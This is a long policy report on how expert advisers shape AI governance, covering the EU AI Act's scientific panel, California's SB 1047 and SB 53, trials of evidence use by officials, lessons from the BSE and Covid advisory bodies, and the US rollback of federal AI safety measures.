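The AI Office can now get help from a scientific panel that the Commission appointed under the Act on 1 June 2026. Its 60 members serve renewable two-year terms, must be independent of any AI developer, and publish declarations of interest. At least 80 per cent must come from the EU or closely associated countries such as Norway, and no country may have more than three members.

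Four of the code's 13 drafters are on the panel: Bengio, Samwald, Anderljung and Castets-Renard. Other members include Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, chairs the panel. People worried about the dangers of frontier models are well represented, alongside specialists in law, medicine and other fields.

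The panel can trigger formal action, unlike most advisory bodies. A simple majority of its members can send the AI Office an alert about a model. The alert allows the Commission to demand information, run an evaluation or ask for changes. It can also lead the Commission to classify the model as posing systemic risk, even if the model is below the computing threshold. One third of the members, or 20 people, can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, but the Office may refuse, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

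The panel's first known contribution was more modest. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which companies lost control of models, how far people can still monitor new models, and AI improving itself. It then contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This is real influence for a four-month-old body, although the Office chose which questions to send. The meeting also covered automated AI research again, a risk that had lost its own entry in the code two years earlier.

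### How much authority did the chairs have?

The chairs had very little formal power. The AI Office chose them, oversaw the drafting and worked closely with the chair who coordinated the text. Afterwards the Office and the AI Board judged whether the code was adequate. If it wasn't, the Commission could write its own common rules.

In practice, the timing made it harder for the Commission to reject the chairs' text. They delivered the final version in July 2025, just over three weeks before the duties applied, which left too little time to consult on a replacement. Rejecting the work of a Turing Award winner and 12 colleagues would also have been embarrassing, especially after the Commission had told companies for months to wait for it. And because the chairs wrote the first version, a company or government that didn't want the code to cover loss of control had to argue for removing it.

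The companies had a different kind of leverage, because a voluntary code would have been nearly useless if no leading developer signed it. The chairs had to write something that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would accept. That probably explains some of the exceptions for outside testing just as well as the Commission's preferences do.

The public drafts don't show how much the chairs decided for themselves. No draft came out between March and July 2025, when the number of safety commitments fell from 16 to 10 and lobbying was heaviest. Outsiders can see what changed in those four months, but not whether the chairs, the AI Office or the companies proposed the changes.

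In the first draft, Oliver and colleagues called the code a temporary bridge until the EU adopts formal technical standards. The AI Office can encourage updates in the meantime. It also decides what phrases such as "adequately qualified" mean when a company says it could not find an outside evaluator.

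## Do expert advisers change what lawmakers decide?

Experts drafted the EU's code, and regulators then endorsed it. Experts who advise legislators have less control, because the legislators may use their work, cut it or never read it.

In the US Congress, much of this advice comes from aides. There are about 12,000 of them, and their average age is 27, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). Few have advanced scientific training. Crowley, Scott and colleagues found in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* that only about 16 per cent of the 96 congressional offices they studied in 2019 had anyone with a doctorate in any subject.

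### What a technical aide does

Suppose a senator wants AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. The senator's aide has to work out which companies, models and abilities to cover, when the tests should happen and who sees the results. Lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel turn these instructions into a formal bill, and the aide checks that the bill still makes technical sense. For example, a rule for models trained with more than 10^26 operations has to count both the initial training and "fine-tuning", a later round of training. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rule by stopping the initial training just below the threshold and finishing the job as fine-tuning.

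Aides also write questions for hearings. A senator usually gets about five minutes with a witness, so a vague question wastes time. "Do you take safety seriously?" has only one possible answer, whereas "Do you test models before your own staff use them?" can add new information to the record. The aide also writes follow-ups in case the witness evades the question, and sends further questions in writing after the hearing.

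Amendments often arrive with little warning, and someone has to spot that a small change to the definition of "deploy", for example, would exempt every model a company uses only internally. Committees also publish reports alongside their bills, and an aide can add a sentence telling an agency to produce, say, a plan within 180 days for testing frontier models. This language usually isn't legally binding, but an agency that ignores it will face the same legislators when it next asks for money. Before a vote, the aide writes a short memo on what the bill does, who supports it and how the senator should vote, and on a minor bill the senator may read nothing else.

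A clause in an AI bill can rarely be traced to one of these advisers. In 2023, Politico showed that Senator Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI developers, had a Horizon fellow on his staff, but it could not show that the fellow had written any part of the proposal.

Outside advisers leave better records because they want the credit. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI, started briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024 and asking them to sign a public statement. Of its first 140 briefings, 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone, according to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a 2026 analysis, describes one possible result. Eleven MPs from three parties, including some who had signed the statement, backed an amendment that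 would require the government to report on possible causes of AI emergencies, including superintelligent AI. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment when the analysis appeared. The briefings may well have helped, but MPs who agree to a briefing are probably already more worried about AI than those who decline.

### California's veto and second attempt

There is a much fuller record in California, where the experts published their advice and the legislature kept dated versions of the bill.

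In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, got a bill called SB 1047 through the legislature. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

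Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. He also announced that three experts would help the state design better rules: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for work on image recognition; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 that August, so Newsom could be fairly sure that the group would not simply advise him to sign the same bill if it returned.

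The group issued a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and published a 53-page final report on 17 June, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report's lead writer, Rishi Bommasani, and another contributor, Anka Reuel, were also vice-chairs for the EU's code, which came out three weeks later. Deborah Raji, who had criticised the idea of licensing AI companies, also contributed to the report.

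*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that governments know too little about frontier models and should start by making companies disclose more. It did not endorse or oppose any particular bill. The table compares its main recommendations with SB 53, the law that followed, and with the bill Newsom had vetoed.

| The report's recommendation | SB 53 (2025) | SB 1047 (2024) |
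|---|---|---|
| Disclose more about safety, security and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework; every frontier developer publishes a report with each new model | Published safety plans |
| Protect whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers; large developers provide an anonymous channel | Similar protection |
| Collect reports of harmful incidents | Developers tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reports to the attorney general within 72 hours |
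| Encourage outside evaluation and give independent researchers legal protection | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any; no protection for researchers | Compulsory yearly audits |
| Combine computing power with other measures when deciding which models to cover | 10^26 operations, plus company revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | 10^26 operations, plus training costs above $100 million |
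| Disclose where training data comes from | Nothing new, since another California law already dealt with training data | Nothing |

The match is good on disclosure, whistleblowers and incidents, and poor on outside evaluation. But the right-hand column shows that Wiener had proposed most of these measures before the group existed. SB 53 left out the compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement and the attorney general's power to sue over a catastrophe. A developer that breaks the new law faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, mostly for failing to publish, report or follow its own framework.

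The dates also help separate the group's influence from Wiener's. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the state Senate first passed it on 28 May, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). At that point it dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, which were both left over from SB 1047 and had been in the bill before the group's March draft. Wiener added the duties to publish and report in July, a few weeks after the final report. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency "perhaps gave the green light" for this. The July version also included outside audits, starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed them in September even though the experts had supported outside evaluation.

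Hardly any of this involved changing legislators' minds. The state senate approved the final text of SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9 and that of SB 53 by 29 to 8 (the second count is from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)). Governor Newsom was the one who changed his position, signing SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener learned from the report what Newsom was likely to accept, and Newsom would have found it awkward to reject a bill that drew on the advice of experts he had chosen.

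Newsom had other reasons to sign SB 53. It was weaker than the bill he had vetoed, and it mostly required what the leading developers already did voluntarily or would soon do under the EU's code. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before he signed. It also had organised support throughout, because three advocacy groups sponsored it: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Newsom pointed to the lack of a comprehensive federal framework and called the law a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). Wiener might have offered a disclosure bill after the veto even without the report. I think crediting the experts with the law would go too far, but they probably made its disclosure rules broader and Newsom more likely to sign it.

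### Do officials act on evidence?

California is a single case, and there is no way to know what lawmakers there would have decided without the experts. Researchers studying other subjects have come closer to establishing cause and effect by randomly choosing which officials receive advice.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest of these experiments, which involved 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of the mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls to ask whether they were sending such letters.

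About 32 per cent of the towns in the comparison group were using the policy. Attending the session raised that figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, and they may already have been more interested in research. Hjort and colleagues therefore compared all the invited mayors with all those not invited, then scaled up the difference to account for the invited mayors who did not attend. The effect of an invitation alone was roughly 4 points (0.38 × 10.3). The 10.3-point estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to about 21.

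This is still an impressive effect for 45 minutes. But the letters were cheap and uncontroversial, several trials had shown that they worked, and a Brazilian mayor can order them without asking a legislature.

Members of Congress have less freedom to act alone. Crowley and colleagues randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups. They asked staff in the first group what they needed to know about child and family policy, then introduced them to researchers who could help. The second group received only publicly available research materials. Over the next six months, 23 per cent more offices in the first group than in the second introduced bills that mentioned research evidence. Staff in the first group also rated research 7 per cent more useful for understanding issues, but no more useful for deciding on a particular policy.

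The measure of success was generous, since a bill that only called for a new study could count. The trial did not test whether the bills were better or whether Congress passed them.

Another experiment was closer to an aide's job. The political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 legislators in a southern US state on real bills, choosing four of 16 at random for each legislator. Zelizer could then compare legislators' positions on the bills they were briefed on with their positions on the rest. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* presents the results as grounds for optimism about lawmakers. But Zelizer was working for a caucus the legislators already knew, and a stranger giving the same briefings might have had less success.

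### Good evidence often goes unused

Officials might be most receptive to evidence they asked for. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists. Each trial tested a small change to a letter or email, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid fine. City staff had helped design the changes, and lawyers had already approved them.

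The cities later used the tested version in only 27 per cent of cases. They adopted changes that had clearly worked only slightly more often than those that seemed to have made things worse (30 per cent against 25 per cent). Whether the city had been sending a similar letter before the trial mattered far more. Cities kept the change in 14 of 21 cases (67 per cent) when they had, but in only 6 of 52 (12 per cent) when the letter was new. Sending a new letter takes more staff and time than rewording an old one.

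As a result, the cities missed most of the benefit. Adopting everything that worked would have improved the outcomes they cared about by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but the actual improvement was 0.9. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would have helped, the employees ranked higher priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

Cities were also more likely to adopt a change if the employee who had worked on the trial was still there (33 per cent, compared with 19 per cent if the employee had left). With so few trials, this difference could be chance, but it is a discouraging sign for fellowship programmes, whose fellows often leave an office after a year.

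### Officials are too sure of what they read

Even an official who uses a study may misread it. In principle, people should change their minds more when a study is precise and less when it is vague. Statisticians write this as:

new belief = old belief + k × (study result − old belief)

Here k is the weight the study deserves, between 0 and 1. It equals the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the study's variance. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 points, and a study finds 4. If the belief and the study are equally uncertain, k is 0.5 and the new estimate should be 3. If the study's variance is four times the belief's, k is 0.2 and the new estimate should be 2.4.

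Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how closely people follow this rule. About a fifth of their 400 participants were government policymakers, and the rest included researchers and aid staff. Most participants were recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They first said how much they thought a school programme would achieve and how sure they were. They then saw made-up results, randomly set to be better or worse than they had expected and more or less precise.

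People changed their views more in response to good news than bad, and gave too little weight to how precise the results were. By the end they could expect a programme to work almost 10 per cent better than the rule implied, and their ranges of likely effects were 31 per cent too narrow. Researchers were about as biased as policymakers, but the policymakers had started out more confident despite knowing less about the programmes.

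In a separate experiment with 764 of the Brazilian officials, Hjort and colleagues found no sign of the same preference for good news, perhaps because the officials were reading about real studies. But they also underrated large studies. One American study had about 38 times as many participants as another, yet the officials gave it only about five times the relative weight. Vivalt and Coville found that telling people the number of participants instead of giving them a confidence interval partly corrects this, and any aide could do the same.

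### Would AI be any different?

A mayor who hears that reminder letters work can check the trials. No comparable trials exist for AI safety rules, and the harms that most worry many safety researchers have not happened. An adviser on frontier AI therefore has to rely on model tests, forecasts and comparisons with other industries, all of which another expert can dispute. Officials who pay too little attention to uncertainty may then believe whichever expert sounds most certain.

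The one large experiment on AI suggests that legislators' attention can be won without evidence. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some received facts, others a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and the rest only a description of the organisation behind the webinar. Stories raised engagement by 30 per cent compared with the plain description, and facts did no better than stories. However, engagement meant clicking on a link or attending the webinar, so the experiment doesn't show whether either approach changes how legislators vote.

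Legislatures with more staff and resources responded much more. Expert advice may therefore not help most where expertise is scarcest, since a part-time legislator with no staff may never open the email.

Lobbying is another difference. AI companies can send legislators their own experts and threaten to move jobs elsewhere, while no industry was paying people to oppose tax reminders in Brazil. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. Both parties were then willing to defer to academics and other nonpartisan experts, partly because few legislators had settled views on AI. Agreement became harder as companies coordinated their lobbying and bills moved from studying AI to restricting it. Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed legislators, but only 129 offices replied, about 2 per cent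 of those they contacted, and all before ChatGPT came out.

More recent surveys of lawmakers' staff mostly measure what staff want, not what changed their minds. In a poll the Institute for Family Studies reported in February 2026, 57 per cent of congressional aides favoured a mixture of federal and state rules on AI over a single federal one. That is useful to someone drafting a bill, but it doesn't show whether a briefing would change the other aides' minds.

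Big decisions on AI are also rare. A city that doesn't send a useful letter this year can send it next year, but a legislature may pass one major law on frontier models and then leave the subject alone for years. An average effect across 1,818 towns is weak evidence about a single vote like that, where a party leader or governor may matter more than all the briefings combined.

The finding about old and new letters probably carries over best, because it concerns how organisations work rather than the content of the evidence. SB 53, which passed, required the leading developers to keep publishing documents that most of them already produced. The audits, which would have needed a new profession of qualified auditors, were dropped. An aide who wants a testing requirement may similarly do better to add it to a bill that Congress passes every year, such as the defence authorisation bill, than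 to write a separate one.

Legislators have asked for something more permanent than a visiting expert. Those interviewed about health policy for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* unanimously chose independent research agencies as the most useful and practical way to get more evidence into their work. California already has such a body for health insurance bills. Several of the legislators interviewed thought closer ties with universities would also make the legislature less dependent on lobbyists.

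## What do past crises teach about giving governments scientific advice on AI?

Having permanent expert advisers doesn't guarantee good decisions. Britain had chief medical officers, scientific advisers and expert committees during both the BSE crisis of the 1980s and 1990s and the Covid-19 pandemic, yet ministers made serious mistakes in both. Public inquiries later used internal papers that outsiders rarely see to examine what advice ministers got and what they did with it.

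### BSE and the cost of reassurance

In late 1986, British government vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease in cattle. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. Ministers sought advice from a small group of scientists led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood. In February 1989, the group reported that the risk to people appeared remote. It based this partly on scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for over two centuries without apparently infecting anyone. The group added that the consequences would be extremely serious if its judgement was wrong.

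Over the next seven years, ministers and officials often repeated the reassuring part and left out the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the press. In December 1995 John Pattison, who chaired SEAC, the government's expert committee on BSE, accepted an invitation to write to a newspaper. His letter expressed "a high degree of confidence" that beef in the shops was safe and became the basis for a press conference, according to *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD*, a commentary on the inquiry that followed. Three months later, the government announced that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that BSE was the likely cause. The disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

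Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led the inquiry, which reported on 26 October 2000. He found that the government had not lied. Ministers believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an overreaction. But he called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, because the public felt betrayed when the link to human disease came out. He also rejected the popular theory that the agriculture ministry, which was responsible for both farming and food safety, had put farmers first. A department can therefore mislead the public in good faith if its staff worry more about panic than about the danger.

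Phillips also criticized the mixing of advice and policy. The commentary agrees with him that SEAC should have advised the government without appearing to support the beef market. It adds that the agriculture and health ministries had virtually delegated policy-making to the committee. This was convenient for ministers, who could say they were doing what the scientists wanted. But scientists have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept or how much farmers should pay to reduce it. A committee that has in effect set a policy also has a reason to defend it, so it is less reliable at reporting bad news.

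On the day of publication, the government told Parliament it would look closely at the role of scientific committees and at how it communicated risk (Hansard (2000)), and it faced problems with both again 20 years later.

### What SAGE was asked, and what it wasn't

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no permanent members. In an emergency, the government's chief scientific adviser invites experts who seem relevant. Patrick Vallance, then in that post, called a precautionary meeting about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020. He chaired SAGE with Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. By February 2022, the group had met 105 times, about once a week, and more than 350 scientists had contributed, most of them unpaid.

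Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, concluded in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) that SAGE gave high-quality advice under intense pressure, although it was not designed for such a long emergency. She was more critical of how it chose its members. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to pick people the organisers already knew, and modellers from two London universities dominated an important subgroup. A co-chair of the behavioural science group said there had been no time to search more widely, so only people who could get away from their jobs and families contributed significantly. Relying on unpaid work probably limited who could contribute to the EU's AI code in the same way.

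SAGE also struggled with the questions it received. Some were too detailed for the available evidence and others were too vague, and departments sent requests directly to the subgroups with almost impossible deadlines. The most serious gap was in work on lockdowns. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the inquiry that his group had been slow to study them in detail because it wasn't clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers had not explained their aims or what they would refuse to do, so the scientists had to guess. As a result, they spent too little time in early March studying lockdown, which the government adopted on 23 March.

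That delay mattered because infections were growing exponentially. If infections double every three and a half days, a week's delay allows two doublings, which leaves four times as many. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, struggled with the idea of doubling times, according to notes Vallance made that July. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) called the response "too little, too late". It cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020.

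The modellers were only partly responsible for this. The inquiry found that all four of the UK's governments had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat, and *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (2022) argues that policy at critical times took too little account of the scientific evidence. According to the BBC, Vallance said the scientists had also been wrong to think that milder restrictions could produce a manageable wave of infections.

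SAGE's main written product was its minutes, which gave one agreed view, following a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic that recommended giving ministers a single rounded statement. The minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally rated how confident the group was. Whitty and Vallance described the range of views when they briefed Johnson in person, but this didn't help officials who only read the minutes. Hallett still thought the agreed view was worth having, as it delayed advice by two days at most. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, argued that a prime minister who heard several opinions would simply ask which expert to believe. Hallett proposed keeping the single view but adding the group's level of confidence, the reasons for any uncertainty and a menu of options.

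Before Covid, the government published SAGE's papers only after an emergency had ended. During the pandemic, it began publishing SAGE's advice on 29 May 2020, more than nine weeks into the lockdown, and had released 684 papers and sets of minutes by the end of April 2021 (the UK Government's *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*). Publication let outsiders check the reasoning, but a former head of the office that runs SAGE told the Covid inquiry that it also led to more abuse of SAGE's members, some of whom needed counselling and security advice (openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*).

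Hallett wants governments to publish technical advice at the earliest opportunity, with exceptions for matters such as national security. In its reply, the UK Government (2026) promised to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, but said the government of the day should weigh the risks of disclosure against factors including "public opinion". Phillips had warned against such reasoning. A government that withholds advice because of how people might react is likely to do so when the advice is most alarming.

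Johnson's ministers often said they were "following the science". In a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Government Office for Science called the phrase unhelpful if it hid that scientists advise and elected politicians decide. The phrase had much the same effect as the delegation to SEAC, because it let ministers present a choice between lives, schooling and jobs as a technical finding.

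The inquiry's first report, on preparedness, came out on 18 July 2024 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports*). Hallett found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and that groupthink had often weakened the advice. Ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not challenged it enough.

### Can an adviser avoid taking sides?

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles a scientist can take in politics. Suppose a minister is considering whether the government should test frontier models before their release. A "pure scientist" publishes research on how models behave and leaves others to find a use for it. A "science arbiter" answers the minister's factual questions, such as whether a given model could help someone make a biological weapon. An "issue advocate" argues for one policy, perhaps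 compulsory testing. An "honest broker" sets out several policies, from compulsory testing to no new rules, explains the likely effects of each, and leaves the choice to the minister.

Pielke considers all four roles legitimate but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists promote a policy while claiming only to report the facts. Pattison's letter about beef came close to this. The SAGE modellers, by contrast, mostly acted as arbiters when ministers needed a broker to put lockdown on the list of options.

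Critics doubt that anyone can keep these roles apart. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A simple calculation shows why. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from missing a real danger, and p the probability that the danger is real. An adviser who wants to minimise the expected harm should give a warning when:

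p > F / (F + M)

If missing a danger is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, an adviser should warn the minister when the probability of danger is above 10 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. Two honest advisers who both put the probability at 20 per cent could therefore give opposite advice if they weigh the two mistakes differently.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that advisers should report the 20 per cent and let someone else decide what to do about it. This moves much of the value judgement to the minister, where it belongs, but the adviser still has to make some of it when choosing which studies to trust. A broker also has to decide which options to list, and may leave out a ban because it seems absurd or politically impossible.

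The critics are right that the line is blurred, but Pielke's distinction is still a useful standard. Pielke thought a varied committee could do the job better than one person, since its members are likely to notice one another's omissions. This matters for AI because many leading experts have already taken sides. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported California's SB 1047 in 2024 while chairing an international report that recommends no policies. He can reasonably do both if readers know he supported the bill and some of his co-writers disagree with him.

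### How three AI bodies compare

Bengio's project, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and summarises research on general-purpose AI for governments. The first full edition came out in January 2025 with 96 contributing experts, and the second followed in February 2026 with more than 100. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated people to advise on the first edition. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, but the experts control the content.

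The UN General Assembly created its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. Under its mandate, the panel is to produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The mandate excludes military uses of AI.

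The American effort began with a White House task force on AI, which first met officially on 15 October 2026. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The task force has 120 days for its own work, so the council's report needs to arrive by about mid-February 2027 to be of much use.

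BSE and Covid suggest six questions that an outsider can ask about any of these bodies.

| Question | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | US council's risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it have people and support in place before it was needed? | Partly: it has a secretariat, but no law or treaty guarantees its future | Yes, with members on three-year terms | Partly: the members were already in post, but the task is new |
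| Does the public see the advice promptly? | Yes | Yes, if it follows its mandate | Not yet clear |
| Does it draw on a wide range of fields? | Partly: many countries, but mostly AI researchers | Yes, with limits on members from any one country | Poorly: mostly technology executives and investors |
| Does it record dissent? | Partly: it describes disagreements but rarely who holds which view | Depends on how it writes its reports | Not yet clear |
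| Does it state how uncertain it is? | Mostly: it describes gaps in the evidence but gives few probabilities | Depends on how it writes its reports | Not yet clear |
| Do particular politicians have to decide what to do? | No: it leaves policy to governments, but none has to respond | No, for the same reason | Yes, the White House asked for it |

The first question matters because improvising in an emergency is slow and expensive. Northern Ireland had no group to interpret SAGE's advice for its ministers until 27 April 2020. Hallett notes that setting one up had to wait for one official to return from sick leave. Public Health England had a budget of £287 million in the year before the pandemic, and the government later allocated £37 billion to the test-and-trace programme, about 129 times as much. Earlier spending would not have replaced all of that, but laboratory networks and groups of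 trained modellers take longer than a week to build. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart are the nearest equivalents for AI, since none of the three advisory bodies tests models itself.

The American report has the clearest audience, because the president's own task force asked for it, chose the topics and has the power to act on the findings. SAGE's modellers would probably have welcomed such a direct request. But the council is the least independent of the three bodies. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) named its first members in March, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the investor Marc Andreessen. They know the industry far better than most academics do, but they would also bear some of the cost if the council recommended strict controls. The White House's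 *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the council's job as recommending ways to strengthen American leadership in science and technology, so a report on the dangers of AI is a somewhat awkward fit.

American law generally requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced in their points of view and to let the public see their papers, with exceptions such as classified information. The council's risk report will be a good test of both rules. The administration's record gives some reason to doubt that the report will be published. ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August why the US testing body had stopped releasing its results.

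The two international bodies are more independent, but ministers can praise their reports without acting on them. The International AI Safety Report is closer to Pielke's arbiter than to his honest broker, because it explains risks and technical safeguards without comparing the policies a minister could choose. Including Hallett's menu of options would make it more useful, but governments that disagree about regulation might then be less willing to support it. The EU's scientific panel on AI partly avoids the problem of inaction, since its formal alerts can lead the European Commission to act.

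The British institute's letter to Andy Burnham in November 2026 meets several of the tests. It was public, and in it the directors admitted uncertainty and left the decisions to the prime minister. But a short letter from the directors could not show how much their researchers disagreed, and SAGE's minutes had the same weakness.

During the BSE crisis in the 1990s, the temptation was to leave out the alarming parts of the advice. A government adviser who worries about AI may instead be tempted to leave out the reassuring parts, which would also damage trust once people learned about it.

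### Where the comparison breaks down

During Covid, scientists could study infections, hospital admissions and deaths using data that came largely from public bodies. Several university teams built competing models of the epidemic and compared them at the same meetings. AI companies hold most of the important information about their models, including how they trained them, what their own tests found and how often the models have misbehaved. Even the British institute can test unreleased models only with the companies' permission. A broad, well-run panel can't do much without access to this evidence, so advisers on AI need a right to information from companies, which neither inquiry had much reason to recommend.

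The worst AI harms also have no precedent. Epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to learn from, and within weeks they could compare their forecasts with the number of people in hospital. Nobody can check a forecast of humans losing control of AI in this way. BSE is a better comparison, because no human cases of the disease were known when Southwood's group reported. The scientists relied on an analogy with scrapie, which turned out to be misleading. Advisers on AI also use analogies, such as with nuclear power or aviation, and should say how much their conclusions depend on them.

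This makes a single agreed view less suitable for AI than it was for Covid. If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent and another at 30 per cent, an average of about 15 per cent hides the most important fact, that they disagree so widely. Van-Tam's worry about ministers picking a favourite expert still applies, but a short explanation of why the estimates differ would help more than a compromise. Some lesser harms are becoming easier to study. Advisers on cyberattacks, for example, have had real incidents to examine since AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026.

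The other difference is speed. Work on the first International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3 that were much better than those of earlier models, and Bengio had to add a note about them before publication in January. The team has since published shorter updates between editions, including two in late 2025. The British institute reported that some abilities doubled every eight months. At that rate, performance would rise by about 40 per cent during the American task force's 120 days (2^(4/8) ≈ 1.41).

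SAGE met about once a week to keep up with the virus, but it could stop when the emergency ended. AI has no obvious end point, and unpaid experts can't sustain that pace for years. The British government plans to write guidance by 2027 on when to compensate universities and companies whose staff spend long periods working for SAGE.

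## What happened to US federal AI safety measures after January 2025?

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI, within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. Biden had signed it less than 15 months earlier, and Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to revoke it. The order was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda that Trump cancelled together.

Agencies had already finished much of the work, and revoking Biden's order didn't withdraw their reports or dismiss the people they had hired because of it. On 23 January Trump therefore signed a second order directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to drop or change whatever got in the way of American dominance in AI.

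### What went, and how quickly

| In place on 19 January 2025 | What became of it | Instrument | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Trump revoked it | Executive Order 14148 | 20 January 2025 (same day) |
| Developers' duty to report on training and safety tests | It ended with the order | None needed | Same day |
| Homeland security AI board | It lost all its members | Memo from the department's acting secretary | Same day |
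| Guidance on agencies' own use of AI | The White House budget office rewrote it and kept many safeguards | Two new memoranda | 3 April 2025 (day 73) |
| "Diffusion rule" on chip exports worldwide | The Commerce Department dropped it | Announcement that Commerce would not enforce it | 13 May 2025 (day 113) |
| Limits on selling advanced chips to China | Commerce first tightened them, then loosened them | Licensing decisions and rule changes | From April 2025 |
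| US AI Safety Institute | It got a new name and new priorities | Announcement by the commerce secretary | 3 June 2025 (day 134) |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Testing continued | None | No clear break |
| National security memorandum on AI | Trump issued his own | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | 5 June 2026 (day 501) |

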